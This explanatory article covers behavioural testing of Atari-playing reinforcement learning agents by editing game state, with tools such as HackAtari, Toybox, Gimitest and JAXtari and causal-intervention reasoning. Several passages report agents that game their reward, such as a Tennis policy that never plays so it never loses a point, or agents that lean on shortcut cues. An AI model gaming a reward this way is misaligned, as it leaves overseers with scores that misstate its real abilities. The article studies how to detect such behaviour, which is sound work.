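# Testing game-playing reinforcement learning agents by changing the game state

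## Game-playing agents, game state and what a behavioural test is

In a behavioural test of a game-playing agent, the tester puts a trained agent into a chosen game situation and checks whether it meets a stated requirement. The requirement might be that an agent playing Pong, Atari's table-tennis game, still returns the ball when its opponent doesn't move. These agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its choices to collect more of them. Researchers usually judge them by the points they score over whole games, whereas a behavioural test checks one stated ability in one prepared situation.

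### Breakout as a reinforcement learning problem

The Atari 2600 game Breakout is simple enough to illustrate all the vocabulary. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball into a wall of coloured bricks at the top. According to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the current documentation for the standard Atari research software, the player has five lives and four possible moves: do nothing, fire, go right and go left. Firing serves the ball. Destroying a brick earns points, and how many depends on its colour.

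The *agent* is the program that plays. At each step it picks one of the four *actions*, and the points that follow are its *reward*. An *episode* is one game, from the reset to the loss of the last life, and the score is the sum of its rewards. The *policy* is the learned rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it receives from the game.

The *game state* is the full set of internal values from which the game computes what happens next. In Breakout, these include the positions of the paddle and ball, the ball's speed and direction, the remaining bricks, the score and the lives. The *observation* is the part that reaches the agent, usually less than the full state. In the Breakout set-up of *IxDRL* (2023), a toolkit for analysing trained agents, the observation consists of four consecutive greyscale screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels. A single image would show the ball's position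 but not its direction. Stacking several frames makes the direction detectable, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

In the formal version, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of game states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. A transition function $P$ gives the next state from the current state and action (or the probabilities of several next states, if the game contains chance), and a reward function $R$ gives the points. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing trained policies, add an observation function $O$, which maps the game state to what the agent receives and may leave part of it out. With $\pi$ for the policy, one step of play is

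$$o_t = O(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term *Markov property* for the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision, and warns that in real systems the agent often does not observe the full state. The game runs on $s_t$, but the policy receives only $o_t$ (or, with stacked frames, the last four values of $O$). If two game states differ only in something that $O$ leaves out, the policy responds to both in the same way.

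### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most research on Atari agents runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced it as a way to compare general-purpose agents across dozens of games that were not designed for such research. The ALE runs the original cartridge code inside Stella, an emulator, which is a program that imitates the console's hardware. The console dates from 1977 and has 128 bytes of working memory (RAM) and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels. A cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and the joystick and its button allow 18 distinct actions. A layer of software on top of the emulator extracts the score and detects the end of the game. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous step.

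An agent can receive the colour image, a greyscale version of it, or the 128 bytes of RAM, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. The RAM is very nearly the full game state. The emulator also has registers and timers, but Machado and colleagues note that the RAM and the joystick inputs are enough to infer what comes next. The bytes are unlabelled, so the ALE's output does not show which one holds the ball's height or the number of lives. For this reason, *Toybox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) calls the emulated games "functionally black boxes". Raw memory does not clearly help a learning agent either. When Bellemare and colleagues gave one agent the RAM instead of the screen, it did no better than the image-based agents. They suspected that the image carries structure that is hard to extract from the bits.

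The platform became famous through the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play directly from screen pixels. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, dates the DQN to a 2013 paper by Mnih and colleagues that reported human-level play in six games. By 2020, another group had reported success in 57 games.

These results nearly always come from agents that were trained and scored on the same game. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their algorithms on five games and evaluated them on fifty others, but in each of the fifty they trained a new agent for 5,000 episodes and then scored it on 500 more episodes of the same game. Tuning and evaluating on different games guards against an algorithm whose settings suit only a few familiar games. It does not measure how an agent that has learned Breakout would cope with a Breakout situation it has never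 encountered.

### What a score leaves open

Some agents score highly without playing the game in a way a human would recognise. In Tennis and Double Dunk, Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy in their comparison took no action at all, because a player who refuses to play never loses a point. Machado and colleagues mention games in which an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring the game's main goal. Both behaviours are easy to see in a recording.

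Recordings help less when the play looks competent. Machado and colleagues made the problem concrete with an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had built to exploit a quirk of the early ALE. The platform was fully deterministic: each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. The Brute keeps a tree of all the histories of actions and observations it has been through, works out which branch paid best, and follows that branch again, with an occasional random action to look for something better. This is closer to memorising a route than to learning a game. They then reran the experiment with *sticky actions*, a rule under which the emulator, with probability 0.25 at each time step, repeats the previous action and ignores the agent's new one. The average scores were:

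| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

On the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scores about twice as high as DQN. With sticky actions, the Brute loses about 95% of its Asterix score, while DQN loses about a tenth. The agents were also trained with sticky actions, so the experiment compares learning methods rather than testing a finished agent. It still shows that scores on the unchanged game could not be used to distinguish a memorised sequence of actions from a policy that reacts to the screen. The ALE's current environments use sticky actions by default, with a probability of 25%.

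Watching a reactive policy play the unmodified game does not settle which part of the screen it reacts to. Pong is the standard example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height closely tracks the ball's. An agent that follows the ball would therefore play much the same as one that follows the opponent's paddle. Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues, on which the paper builds, found that trained agents do rely on the opponent, and that they play worse when the tester hides it or alters its movement.

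More episodes of ordinary Pong would not have revealed this. If two policies choose the same action for every observation that ordinary play produces, they generate the same games and scores, so further episodes of ordinary play cannot distinguish them. They may still choose different actions for observations that ordinary play never produces, but a tester has to create those observations. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) argues similarly that a researcher who cannot intervene on the environment, or look inside it, has only observational data about the agent.

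Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, have since made the general case that outcome scores do not describe behaviour. Their main concern is agents built on language models, though they count reinforcement learning agents among the systems they mean. They borrow the term *equifinality* from the behavioural sciences, for cases in which different processes arrive at the same end. The conference version, by Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, states the claim formally. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of a policy and $\phi(\pi)$ some property of interest, such as its strategy or its robustness. If there are two policies with

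$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B),$$

then $M$ does not identify $\phi$. A behavioural test supplies a further measure $B$, computed from the agent's recorded actions, which differs whenever $\phi$ differs. For the Tennis player who never serves, $B$ could come from the ordinary game. For two Pong policies that act alike throughout ordinary play it could not, because the recordings coincide, and the tester needs recordings from an altered game. Cherep and colleagues accordingly ask for benchmarks that support controlled interventions. Their definition is also a demanding ideal. A real test covers a limited number of situations, and it can separate only policies that behave differently in those.

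Cherep and colleagues cite two cases from simulated robot control that show how little a matching score may imply. Seyde and colleagues (2021) restricted a controller to full power or none and matched the scores of conventional controllers, though such jerky commands could damage a physical machine. Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators that ignore the sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks, and when the sensors became noisy they kept working while the learned policies degraded sharply. In Atari, by contrast, the agent that ignored its surroundings was the brittle one, and the scores alone would not have revealed either result.

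Scores are still useful. Cherep and colleagues defend competitive benchmarks when the metric identifies the property of interest, and Foley and colleagues concede that fitting an agent closely to its training environment is reasonable if it will only ever run there. The problem arises when researchers use a high score to make claims about what the agent has understood.

### Acceptance testing

Foley and colleagues wanted a way to check such claims, and they had to distinguish it from two other practices called testing. In most of machine learning, testing means scoring a model on held-out data, such as pictures that an image classifier's developers kept out of its training set. The result is usually an average that estimates how well the model generalises to more data of the same sort. In software engineering, a unit test runs a small piece of code on a fixed input and compares the output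 with a known right answer. Foley and colleagues consider the closest counterpart in reinforcement learning to be running a new algorithm on small classical problems, such as grid mazes, where a researcher can compute the best policy exactly. That checks the learning algorithm, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent, after fifty million steps of training on Breakout, can do what its developers believe it can.

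They proposed *acceptance testing* to answer that question. The tester treats trained agents as finished products and accepts or rejects each one according to its success in critical tasks under laboratory conditions. The idea is that an agent that has learned a concept should perform similarly in similar states. For example, a tester might require a Breakout agent to be able to hit the ball whatever the angle of the serve. Tosch and colleagues, largely the same team, describe two uses for such tests: evaluating a single agent before deployment, and proving by example that a behaviour can occur under conditions that never arise in the original game. Both papers accompany Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state a tester can edit.

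### The four parts of a behavioural test

Every test of this kind has four parts: the tester prepares a state, runs the agent from it, applies a pass criterion, and repeats.

*Preparing the state* means choosing the situation that the requirement is about. Gross and colleagues give the example of an agent that lands a spaceship. The tester starts it at high altitude with little fuel, which might happen rarely or never in ordinary episodes. In Breakout, the tester might choose which bricks remain or the direction of the ball.

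*Running the agent* means letting the trained policy act from that state onwards, within limits the tester sets in advance. Foley and colleagues gave their agents one life, one level and the equivalent of four minutes of human playing time. The time limit is necessary because Breakout does not launch the ball until the player presses fire, so without it the run would never end if the agent never pressed fire.

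The *pass criterion*, which software engineers call a test oracle, determines whether the run counts as a success. For the spaceship, it could be landing without crashing or running out of fuel. Foley and colleagues wrote each test to stop on success or failure, and counted losing a life or running out of time as failure. The ordinary game score is often a poor criterion because its meaning depends on the starting point. Machado and colleagues make this point about evaluations that begin from moments in recorded human games. A full game of Pong allows 21 points, but an agent that takes over late cannot reach that total however well it plays.

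*Repeating* is necessary because many policies involve chance, so a single success or failure may be luck. Foley and colleagues ran 30 trials for each test condition and reported the aggregate. Such a result applies only to the agent tested, and another agent trained by the same method may behave quite differently. When Tosch and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with one standard algorithm, changing only the random seed, one of the ten averaged below two points in every evaluation.

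## How a platform lets a tester read and change the game

A tester who wants to show a Breakout agent a wall with one brick left has to read the game state, change some of its values and let the game continue. Atari's programmers wrote the cartridges for people with joysticks and had no reason to provide this access, so researchers reload saved game states, overwrite the emulator's memory, write new versions of the games, or attach their own code to the functions through which an agent and a game exchange actions and observations. These methods differ in what they can change, and some replace the original game with a close copy.

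### Saved states and built-in game modes

An emulator is an ordinary program, so it can save a copy of the console's state and load it later. The ALE has functions for both, and planning algorithms use them to try several continuations from the same moment. A tester can use them to play until a situation arises, save the state, and reload it for every trial.

A complete copy of the game state has to include more than the 128 bytes of RAM. NelsonAU's *Fork of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE)*, a modified version of the platform, also gives access to the positions of the paddle controllers, the dials people use to play Breakout. This is meant to give each distinct game situation its own storable state. If a tester restored only the RAM, the dial would keep its current position and the game would move the on-screen paddle to match.

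Somebody reached each saved state by playing, so the tester knows that the game can produce it. Saved states therefore don't help test situations that never occur in play, such as a Pong opponent standing still while the ball moves toward the agent.

The cartridges also contain their own game variants, which players chose with switches on the console. Version 0.6.0 of the ALE, which Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare (2018) document in the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual (v.0.6.0)*, made these variants available to researchers. Researchers select them with the functions `setMode` and `setDifficulty`, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. The variants add many new environments, but only ones that the original programmers thought of. In 2019, Tosch and colleagues still complained that researchers could systematically alter very little about an individual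 game.

### Writing to the emulator's memory

A tester can go beyond the built-in variants by writing new values into the RAM while the game is running. The bytes are unlabelled, so the tester needs a map of what they store. In 2019 Anand and colleagues published AtariARI, which labels the bytes that hold useful facts such as the player's position. In 2023 Delfosse and colleagues published OCAtari, a set of Atari environments built on a fuller map. This map records which bytes control properties of each object on the screen, such as its visibility, position, colour and orientation. OCAtari uses the map to give the agent a list of objects as well as an image.

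*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses the same map to write to the game's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 makes every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same number makes the cars drive side by side in a column. The tool can apply an edit at every step, or only at the reset, for example to start the player in a random place. To remove an object, it keeps overwriting the cells that would make the object appear. It can also replace the reward, which needs no access to the memory.

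Some edits have no effect. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Writing a new height to cell 21 moves the paddle, but cell 50 only holds a result, so the program overwrites any edit to it at the next time step. A tester can tell the two kinds of cell apart by writing a value and advancing the game one step. The old value returns if the cell only holds a result, while play continues from the new value if the game computes from the cell.

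### The LazyEnemy edit in Pong

Even in the right memory cell, a single write is often not enough, because the game's own rules keep running. In HackAtari's LazyEnemy version of Pong, for example, the opponent has to stay frozen from the time it returns the ball until the agent hits the ball back. Some trained agents rely on the opponent's usual tracking of the ball.

No memory cell switches this behaviour on. HackAtari has to produce it from outside by repeating four operations at every step:

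1. Read the ball's horizontal position and the height of the opponent's paddle.
2. Compare the ball's position with its position one step earlier. The agent plays on the right, so if the ball has moved right, it is coming towards the agent.
3. If it is, write into cell 21 the height that the opponent's paddle had when it hit the ball.
4. If it isn't, leave the memory alone, so that the game's own rule moves the paddle.

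If the tool stopped writing during the third operation, the opponent would start following the ball again at once.

Blüml and colleagues, writing a year later about a larger version of HackAtari, describe the edit slightly differently. Their version reads a memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed $v_t$, which is positive when the ball is heading for the agent. With $e_t$ for the height of the opponent's paddle at step $t$, the rule is

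$$e_t \leftarrow \begin{cases} e_{t-1} & \text{if } v_t > 0, \\ e_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each write repeats the paddle's previous height, so the paddle stays where it was when the ball turned round. The result is the same as in the 2024 version, but the tool no longer has to store the ball's earlier position.

Blüml and colleagues regard memory edits as the only practical way to alter the original games, since the source code is proprietary. The edits add almost nothing to the emulator's running time. HackAtari can also change colours by replacing pixel values in the finished image. This works for any game but takes much more computation, and Delfosse and colleagues advise researchers to keep it for testing rather than training.

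### Rewriting the games: Toybox

For Toybox, Tosch and colleagues rewrote Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar (a maze game that resembles Pac-Man) in Rust, a fast compiled language, instead of using the cartridges. They made the games controllable from Python so that researchers could rearrange the bricks or the maze without knowing Rust or recompiling anything. They also wanted each game to replace its ALE counterpart in existing research code through OpenAI Gym, then the usual Python interface between agents and environments.

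Each Toybox game keeps its data in two structures. `Config` holds what normally stays fixed during an episode, and `State` holds what may change between frames, such as the ball's position. A tester can pause the game at any frame, export the data as JSON (a text format that Python can convert to lists and dictionaries), edit it, write it back and resume.

The code that Tosch and colleagues published for one of their Amidar tests shows how little this takes. The test replaces the game's enemies with five that hunt the player:

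1. `get_config_json` fetches the configuration.
2. The script sets the list called `enemies` to an empty list, which deletes all the existing enemies.
3. It adds five entries of the type `EnemyTargetPlayer`, each with a starting point and an initial direction. An enemy of this type wanders at random until it has the player in its line of sight, and then moves towards the player.
4. `write_config_json` returns the edited configuration to the game.
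5. The script resets the environment, because the game reads `Config` when an episode begins.
6. It runs 30 trials with the trained agent. Each lasts until the player dies or a step limit runs out, and the script logs every step.

The printed code resets only once, before the loop over the trials, so anyone who reuses it should check that every trial starts from the same situation. To change a game halfway through, a tester would instead edit `State` and resume without a reset.

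The test depends on a rule that makes enemies chase the player, which Tosch and colleagues first had to program in Rust because the JSON file can select a rule and set its values but can't define a new one. They needed the new rule because the original Amidar enemies appear to travel in fixed loops, probably read from a table of positions. If a tester moves such an enemy next to the player, it jumps to the next position in its table at the following step, so the edit fails much as it does in Pong's cell 50. Toybox offers four movement rules for enemies: following the table, bouncing diagonally, turning randomly at each junction, and chasing the player.

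Direct access to the state also helps with measurement. In a Space Invaders test, Tosch and colleagues recorded the player's position at every step, which takes a single query in Toybox. Each of their experiments took at most 200 lines of code, not counting the code that loads the trained agents.

### Toybox's speed and fidelity

Agents learn from millions of frames, so nobody would have adopted an editable game that ran slowly. Tosch and colleagues timed Toybox and the ALE on a MacBook Air, over 30 runs of 10,000 steps each. The results, in thousands of frames per second, were:

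| Game | ALE, raw | Toybox, raw | ALE, through Gym | Toybox, through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

When used directly, Toybox's Breakout is more than four times as fast as the ALE's. Most researchers would have used Gym, however, which slows both platforms by about 95%. Toybox's lead then shrinks, but it is still twice as fast in Breakout and about a third faster in Space Invaders, so letting testers read and change the game did not make it slower than the ALE.

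It was harder to establish that the rewritten games matched the originals. Tosch and colleagues had neither the source code nor a formal specification of the games, and the informal descriptions contain mistakes. For example, Atari's own Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that does not exist. Comparing screen images frame by frame would not have worked, since the rewritten Breakout and Space Invaders contain chance elements, and the original Amidar leaves some enemies out of each frame to reduce the load on the hardware. Tosch and colleagues asked Atari enthusiasts for comments but didn't treat human judgement as sufficient, because people and neural networks are sensitive to different details.

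They compared the scores of trained agents instead. For each game they trained 30 agents, ten with each of three standard learning algorithms from OpenAI's Baselines collection, changing only the random seed within each group of ten. They trained each agent for 50 million steps and evaluated it over 30 games. Scores in the two versions were similar, and the agents ranked in roughly the same order.

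This is reasonable evidence that the rewritten games pose a similar learning problem. The evidence is weaker for Space Invaders, where Toybox contains only the first level and the scores are not comparable. Tosch and colleagues admit that their version is fairly uninteresting, since an agent that moves at random can do quite well. Similar average scores also don't show that the ball leaves the paddle at the same angle in both versions of Breakout, and a behavioural test might depend on that angle.

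### Attaching tests to reset and step: Gimitest

Many environments outside Atari have available source code and keep their values in ordinary Python objects, but they usually lack a convenient way to choose the starting situation. Gross and colleagues built Gimitest for this case. It relies on `reset`, which starts an episode, and `step`, which takes the agent's action and advances the simulation. Nearly all current environments have both functions.

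Gimitest wraps both functions in extra code at run time, without changing the environment's own files. The tester writes a class based on the tool's `GTest` class and fills in whichever methods the test needs. Methods with "configuration" in their name change something, and methods with "test" in their name check something. When the agent acts, Gimitest runs the following sequence:

1. pre-step configuration
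2. pre-step test
3. the environment's original `step`
4. post-step test
5. post-step configuration

After a step, the check runs before the change, so it examines what the game and the agent produced, without the tester's edit. A similar sequence surrounds `reset`. The method that runs just after it is the natural place to prepare a starting state, but by then `reset` has already produced an observation. The tester has to update that observation too, or the agent will base its first decision on the old state.

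Gross and colleagues used this method in Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft safely. They kept the landscape fixed, varied the initial horizontal and vertical force on the craft, each between −1,000 and 1,000, and used the tool to run several search methods for forces that lead to crashes. In Connect Four they placed the first player's opening disc in different columns, and in Waterworld, a simulation of creatures looking for food, they changed the amounts of food and poison. A separate logging class can store every action, observation and reward in a database.

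A wrapper can only change what the environment makes accessible. In Cart Pole, a balancing task, a tester can set the pole's length by assigning a number to a named attribute. An emulated Atari game has no attribute for the ball, so even with a wrapper, a tester would need a memory map like OCAtari's. None of Gross and colleagues' use cases is an Atari game. They have not yet studied environments that depend on separate simulators, such as CARLA for driving, and Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel.

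### Rewriting the games for graphics processors: JAXtari

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) returned to Toybox's approach on a larger scale in *JAXtari*, rewriting 45 Atari games by hand in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for graphics processors (GPUs). The team includes several of HackAtari's developers, who wanted to move away from memory edits.

JAX favours functions that keep no hidden data between calls, which suits testers well. In JAXtari, the `step` function receives the complete game state as an argument and returns the next one. The state is an object with named fields, such as the player's position and the ball's velocity. A tester can save a moment by keeping the object, and change the game by passing an altered copy to the next call. The state also includes the key from which JAX generates random numbers, so repeating a step with the same state and action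 gives the same result.

JAXtari offers two kinds of lasting modification. An *internal* modification replaces part of the game's code, constants or images before JAX compiles the game. A *post-step* modification changes the state after every step, as HackAtari does, but it edits named fields instead of memory cells. Delfosse and colleagues demonstrate both in Kangaroo, a climbing game in which monkeys attack the player. The internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. The post-step version lets that function run, then removes the monkeys from the state after every step. LazyEnemy, which required careful bookkeeping in the emulator, is an option in JAXtari that the tester names when creating the game.

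Internal modifications can also change things that memory edits cannot. The positions of Kangaroo's ladders are fixed in the cartridge and are never in the RAM, so HackAtari cannot change them by writing to memory. JAXtari has ready-made modifications that centre the ladders, mirror them or add a fourth. However, many of the 45 games, including Amidar, have no ready-made modifications yet.

Compiling whole games for a GPU allows thousands of copies to run at once. Delfosse and colleagues report that JAXtari runs at least a million steps per second from screen images on one A100 GPU. The fastest emulator-based alternatives, ALE-VectorEnv and EnvPool, peaked at 360,000 and 280,000 steps per second on a server with two 64-core processors. The average speedup across the games is about fivefold. Pong and Freeway exceed 100 million steps per second if the agent receives a list of objects and JAXtari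 draws no images. Training an agent for 100 million steps took less than an hour from images. For training from object lists, the paper gives a time of at most 12 minutes in one place and under 17 minutes in another. These are the developers' own measurements, and the systems they compared ran on different kinds of hardware, but the results suggest that a tester could train new agents and try them on many altered games within a working day.

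Delfosse and colleagues used four stages to check how closely their copies matched the original games. A language model first compiled a specification of each game from the ALE documentation and the old Atari manuals. A second model listed rules in the specification that the code omitted and code that no rule explained. People then reviewed both lists and, where the code contained something undocumented, played the original next to the copy. Finally, the team trained agents on both versions and compared their learning curves.

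The second and third stages revealed a detail of Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. Reversing a floe's direction normally removes one block from the igloo. In the JAXtari code, reversing removed no block once the igloo was complete, an exception that no manual mentioned. The human reviewers tried this in the original game and found the same exception. The procedure is less reliable against the opposite error, in which a manual describes something the cartridge lacks, like Breakout's missing row of bricks, because a human reviewer has to notice the difference.

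The learning curves cover 15 games, with one algorithm and three random seeds. Delfosse and colleagues describe the final scores as the same order of magnitude as in the ALE, so they could still differ by a factor of several. Their agents also took the same shortcuts on both platforms, for instance in Kangaroo and Bank Heist, which is more relevant to behavioural testing than similar scores. The experiments ran without sticky actions, so they do not show how well the two platforms agree under the ALE's default settings.

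### Fidelity against access

Tosch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none of their four case studies was possible in the ALE, because each resumed play from an arbitrary modified state. Memory maps have since made part of that claim out of date. One of the studies removed shields in Space Invaders to see whether the agent would make more use of the one that remained. HackAtari can now remove the shields in the original game, or shift them sideways by one or three pixels. A tester can even change an opponent's behaviour, as in LazyEnemy, if they can compute the new behaviour outside the game and write it in at every step.

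Memory edits cannot change anything in the cartridge's read-only code, such as Kangaroo's ladders or a table of enemy positions. They are also limited by how the game stores its values. In another of the four studies, Tosch and colleagues launched Breakout's ball at 72 different angles, five degrees apart. A tester could repeat this in the original game only if the few bytes that describe the ball's motion can represent all 72 directions.

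Rewritten games remove these limits, but the tester has to train new agents in them, and the results apply to those agents. Delfosse and colleagues warn that policies do not transfer directly between independently written simulators, because small differences in implementation are enough to disrupt them. If an agent trained on the ALE failed a test in JAXtari, the tester would not know whether the edit or the new version of the game caused the failure. Memory edits avoid this problem because everything outside the edited cells is still the original program. Blüml and colleagues could therefore take most of the agents they tested from the repositories of the researchers who had built them.

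Memory edits are the better choice for testing a claim about an existing Atari agent, as long as they can make the change the test needs. Testing a claim about what a training method tends to produce requires training several agents anyway, and a rewritten game gives the tester far more freedom in what to change.

| Route | What a tester can change | What stays out of reach | Agents it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
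| ALE saved states | The starting moment, chosen from actual play | Situations that play does not produce | Existing Atari agents |
| ALE modes and difficulties | Variants built into the cartridge | Any other variant | Existing Atari agents |
| HackAtari | Values in RAM, colours, rewards | Rules and layouts fixed in the cartridge | Existing Atari agents |
| Toybox | State and configuration of three games | New rules, unless the tester writes Rust | Agents trained in Toybox |
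| Gimitest | Values that a simulator exposes in Python | The inside of an emulated game | Agents trained in that simulator |
| JAXtari | State, rules, images and rewards of 45 games | The ALE's own modes; Atari games not yet rewritten | Agents trained in JAXtari |

Copyright also affects the two approaches differently. The emulator needs the original cartridge code, while JAXtari does not. JAXtari's developers do not distribute Atari's images, so users without a licence get plain coloured rectangles in place of the original figures. An agent trained on those rectangles receives different images from one trained on the ALE.

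A tester also has to consider whether a tool will still run. The ALE remains in active use under the Farama Foundation and recently gained ALE-VectorEnv. HackAtari grew from 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 to more than 224 variations of over 33 games in 2025, and is available as an ordinary Python package, according to its documentation. Gimitest and JAXtari have public code and papers from 2026. JAXtari's developers promise numbered releases and a log of every substantial change to the games, which would let others repeat a test on the same version.

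Toybox looks dormant by comparison. Its repository lists only Python 3.6 and 3.7 as confirmed to work, versions that Python's developers no longer support, and describes its sample behavioural tests as frozen. The games may well still run for someone who recreates the old software, but research code doesn't always keep working. Delfosse and colleagues tried to include CuLE, a 2020 Atari emulator for GPUs, in their speed comparison, but they could not get it to work on current hardware by following the official instructions.

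## Why the game state is changed and not only the picture

Editing the game state requires a memory map or a rewritten game, while painting over part of the screen image requires neither. Since most Atari agents receive only images, painting over the image sometimes works just as well. Whether it does depends on where the edit enters the causal chain from the game to the agent's action and back to the game.

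### From game state to action and back

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, draw most of this chain as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In Breakout it runs as follows:

1. The game state holds the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks.
2. The game's drawing routine turns the state into pixels. This is the observation function $O$.
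3. The agent's network turns the pixels into a number for each possible action.
4. These numbers determine the action.
5. The game computes the next state from the current state and the action, and the chain starts again.

Suppose a tester wants to know what the agent does when a certain brick is missing. If the tester paints the brick black in the image, the image depends on both the game state and the paint, but the brick is still in the game. A ball that flies into the painted gap will bounce off something the agent cannot see. If the tester instead deletes the brick from the game state, the drawing routine produces the gap in the image, and the ball flies through it.

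With $g$ for the tester's painting and $s'_t$ for the edited state, the two kinds of edit are

$$\text{pixel edit:} \quad o'_t = g(O(s_t)), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o'_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

$$\text{state edit:} \quad o'_t = O(s'_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o'_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s'_t, a_t).$$

After a pixel edit, the game still computes the next state from the original $s_t$. The edited image $g(O(s_t))$ may also be one that the game could never draw, and Atrey and colleagues point out that the network's response to such an image may not be well defined.

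### Observing a cue and setting it

Both kinds of edit are interventions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes interventions from observations. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ in the cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, regardless of what would normally determine $X$.

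*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents trained to find a reward pill at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor type indicated which side the pill was on. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill side. In the mazes A knew, both agents turned left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The experimenters then placed the pill independently of the floor. With the pill on the left, B still turned left with probability 0.996, but A's probability fell to 0.536, close to chance. When the experimenters set the floor type instead, it determined A's direction almost every time.

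More recordings of A in its usual mazes would not have helped. With $T$ for the end the agent chooses, $R$ for the side of the pill and $F$ for the floor, the probability after an intervention is

$$P(T = \text{left} \mid do(R = \text{left})) = \sum_{f} P(T = \text{left} \mid F = f, R = \text{left}) \, P(F = f).$$

The sum includes the case where the pill is on the left but the floor is the one that normally goes with a pill on the right. That case never occurs in A's usual mazes, so someone has to create it. In Pong, the opponent's paddle is related to the ball in the same way as the floor is related to the pill.

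The effect of an edit is a difference between two such interventions. Let $B$ be some measure of the agent's behaviour during a run, such as the points it scores or whether it returns the ball. The effect of changing state $s$ into $s'$ is

$$\Delta_B(s \to s') = \mathbb{E}[B \mid do(S = s')] - \mathbb{E}[B \mid do(S = s)].$$

The policy, the rules of the game and the time limit are the same in both terms, and $s'$ differs from $s$ only in what the tester meant to change. The second term also contains a $do$ because the tester should load the unchanged state the same way as the changed one. Otherwise the tester could mistake a side effect of loading for an effect of the edit. The expectations average over random outcomes, and in a simulator the tester can also give both runs the same random seed.

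Another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments shows why two interventions have to be compared. An agent had to collect a reward behind a door that was sometimes closed, and a key in the room opened it. In ordinary runs, the agent got the reward with probability 0.974 when it took the key and 0.989 when it did not, so the key looks useless. But the agent skipped the key only when the door was already open. When the experimenters decided whether the agent got the key, the probabilities were 0.979 with it and 0.497 without it, so having the key raised the probability of reward by about 0.48.

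### Three classes of image change

The requirement that $s'$ differ "only in what the tester meant to change" is harder to meet than it sounds, because moving one object changes its distance from all the others. Atrey and colleagues sort image changes into three classes according to what else changes with the pixels. They use the term *semantic concepts* for the things people use to describe play, such as a tunnel through the bricks or an enemy close to the player.

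| Class | Changes the game state? | Changes the concepts in question? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Blurring a patch of the Breakout screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Mirroring Breakout's bricks, ball and paddle from left to right |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Moving the Amidar player to another part of the maze |

Distorting the picture can show that the network is sensitive to certain pixels, but not what the agent would do in a different game situation, because the game itself hasn't changed. The mirrored Breakout screen is a different game situation with the same tunnel, and the ball and paddle are in the same positions relative to it, so an agent that aims at tunnels should aim at this one too.

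A *fat-hand* intervention, a term from causal modelling, changes more than its target. A tester who moves the Amidar player away from an enemy also changes which unpainted lines are nearby, and either change could explain what the agent does next. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. If a tester shifts only Breakout's bricks to the left, the tunnel keeps its shape but is now further from a paddle on the right. The added distance doesn't matter for a claim about recognising tunnels, but it makes the edit fat-handed for a claim about aiming from a given distance. For this reason, when Atrey and colleagues used the edit to check a claim about tunnels, they also ran a version with the ball and paddle moved to the left.

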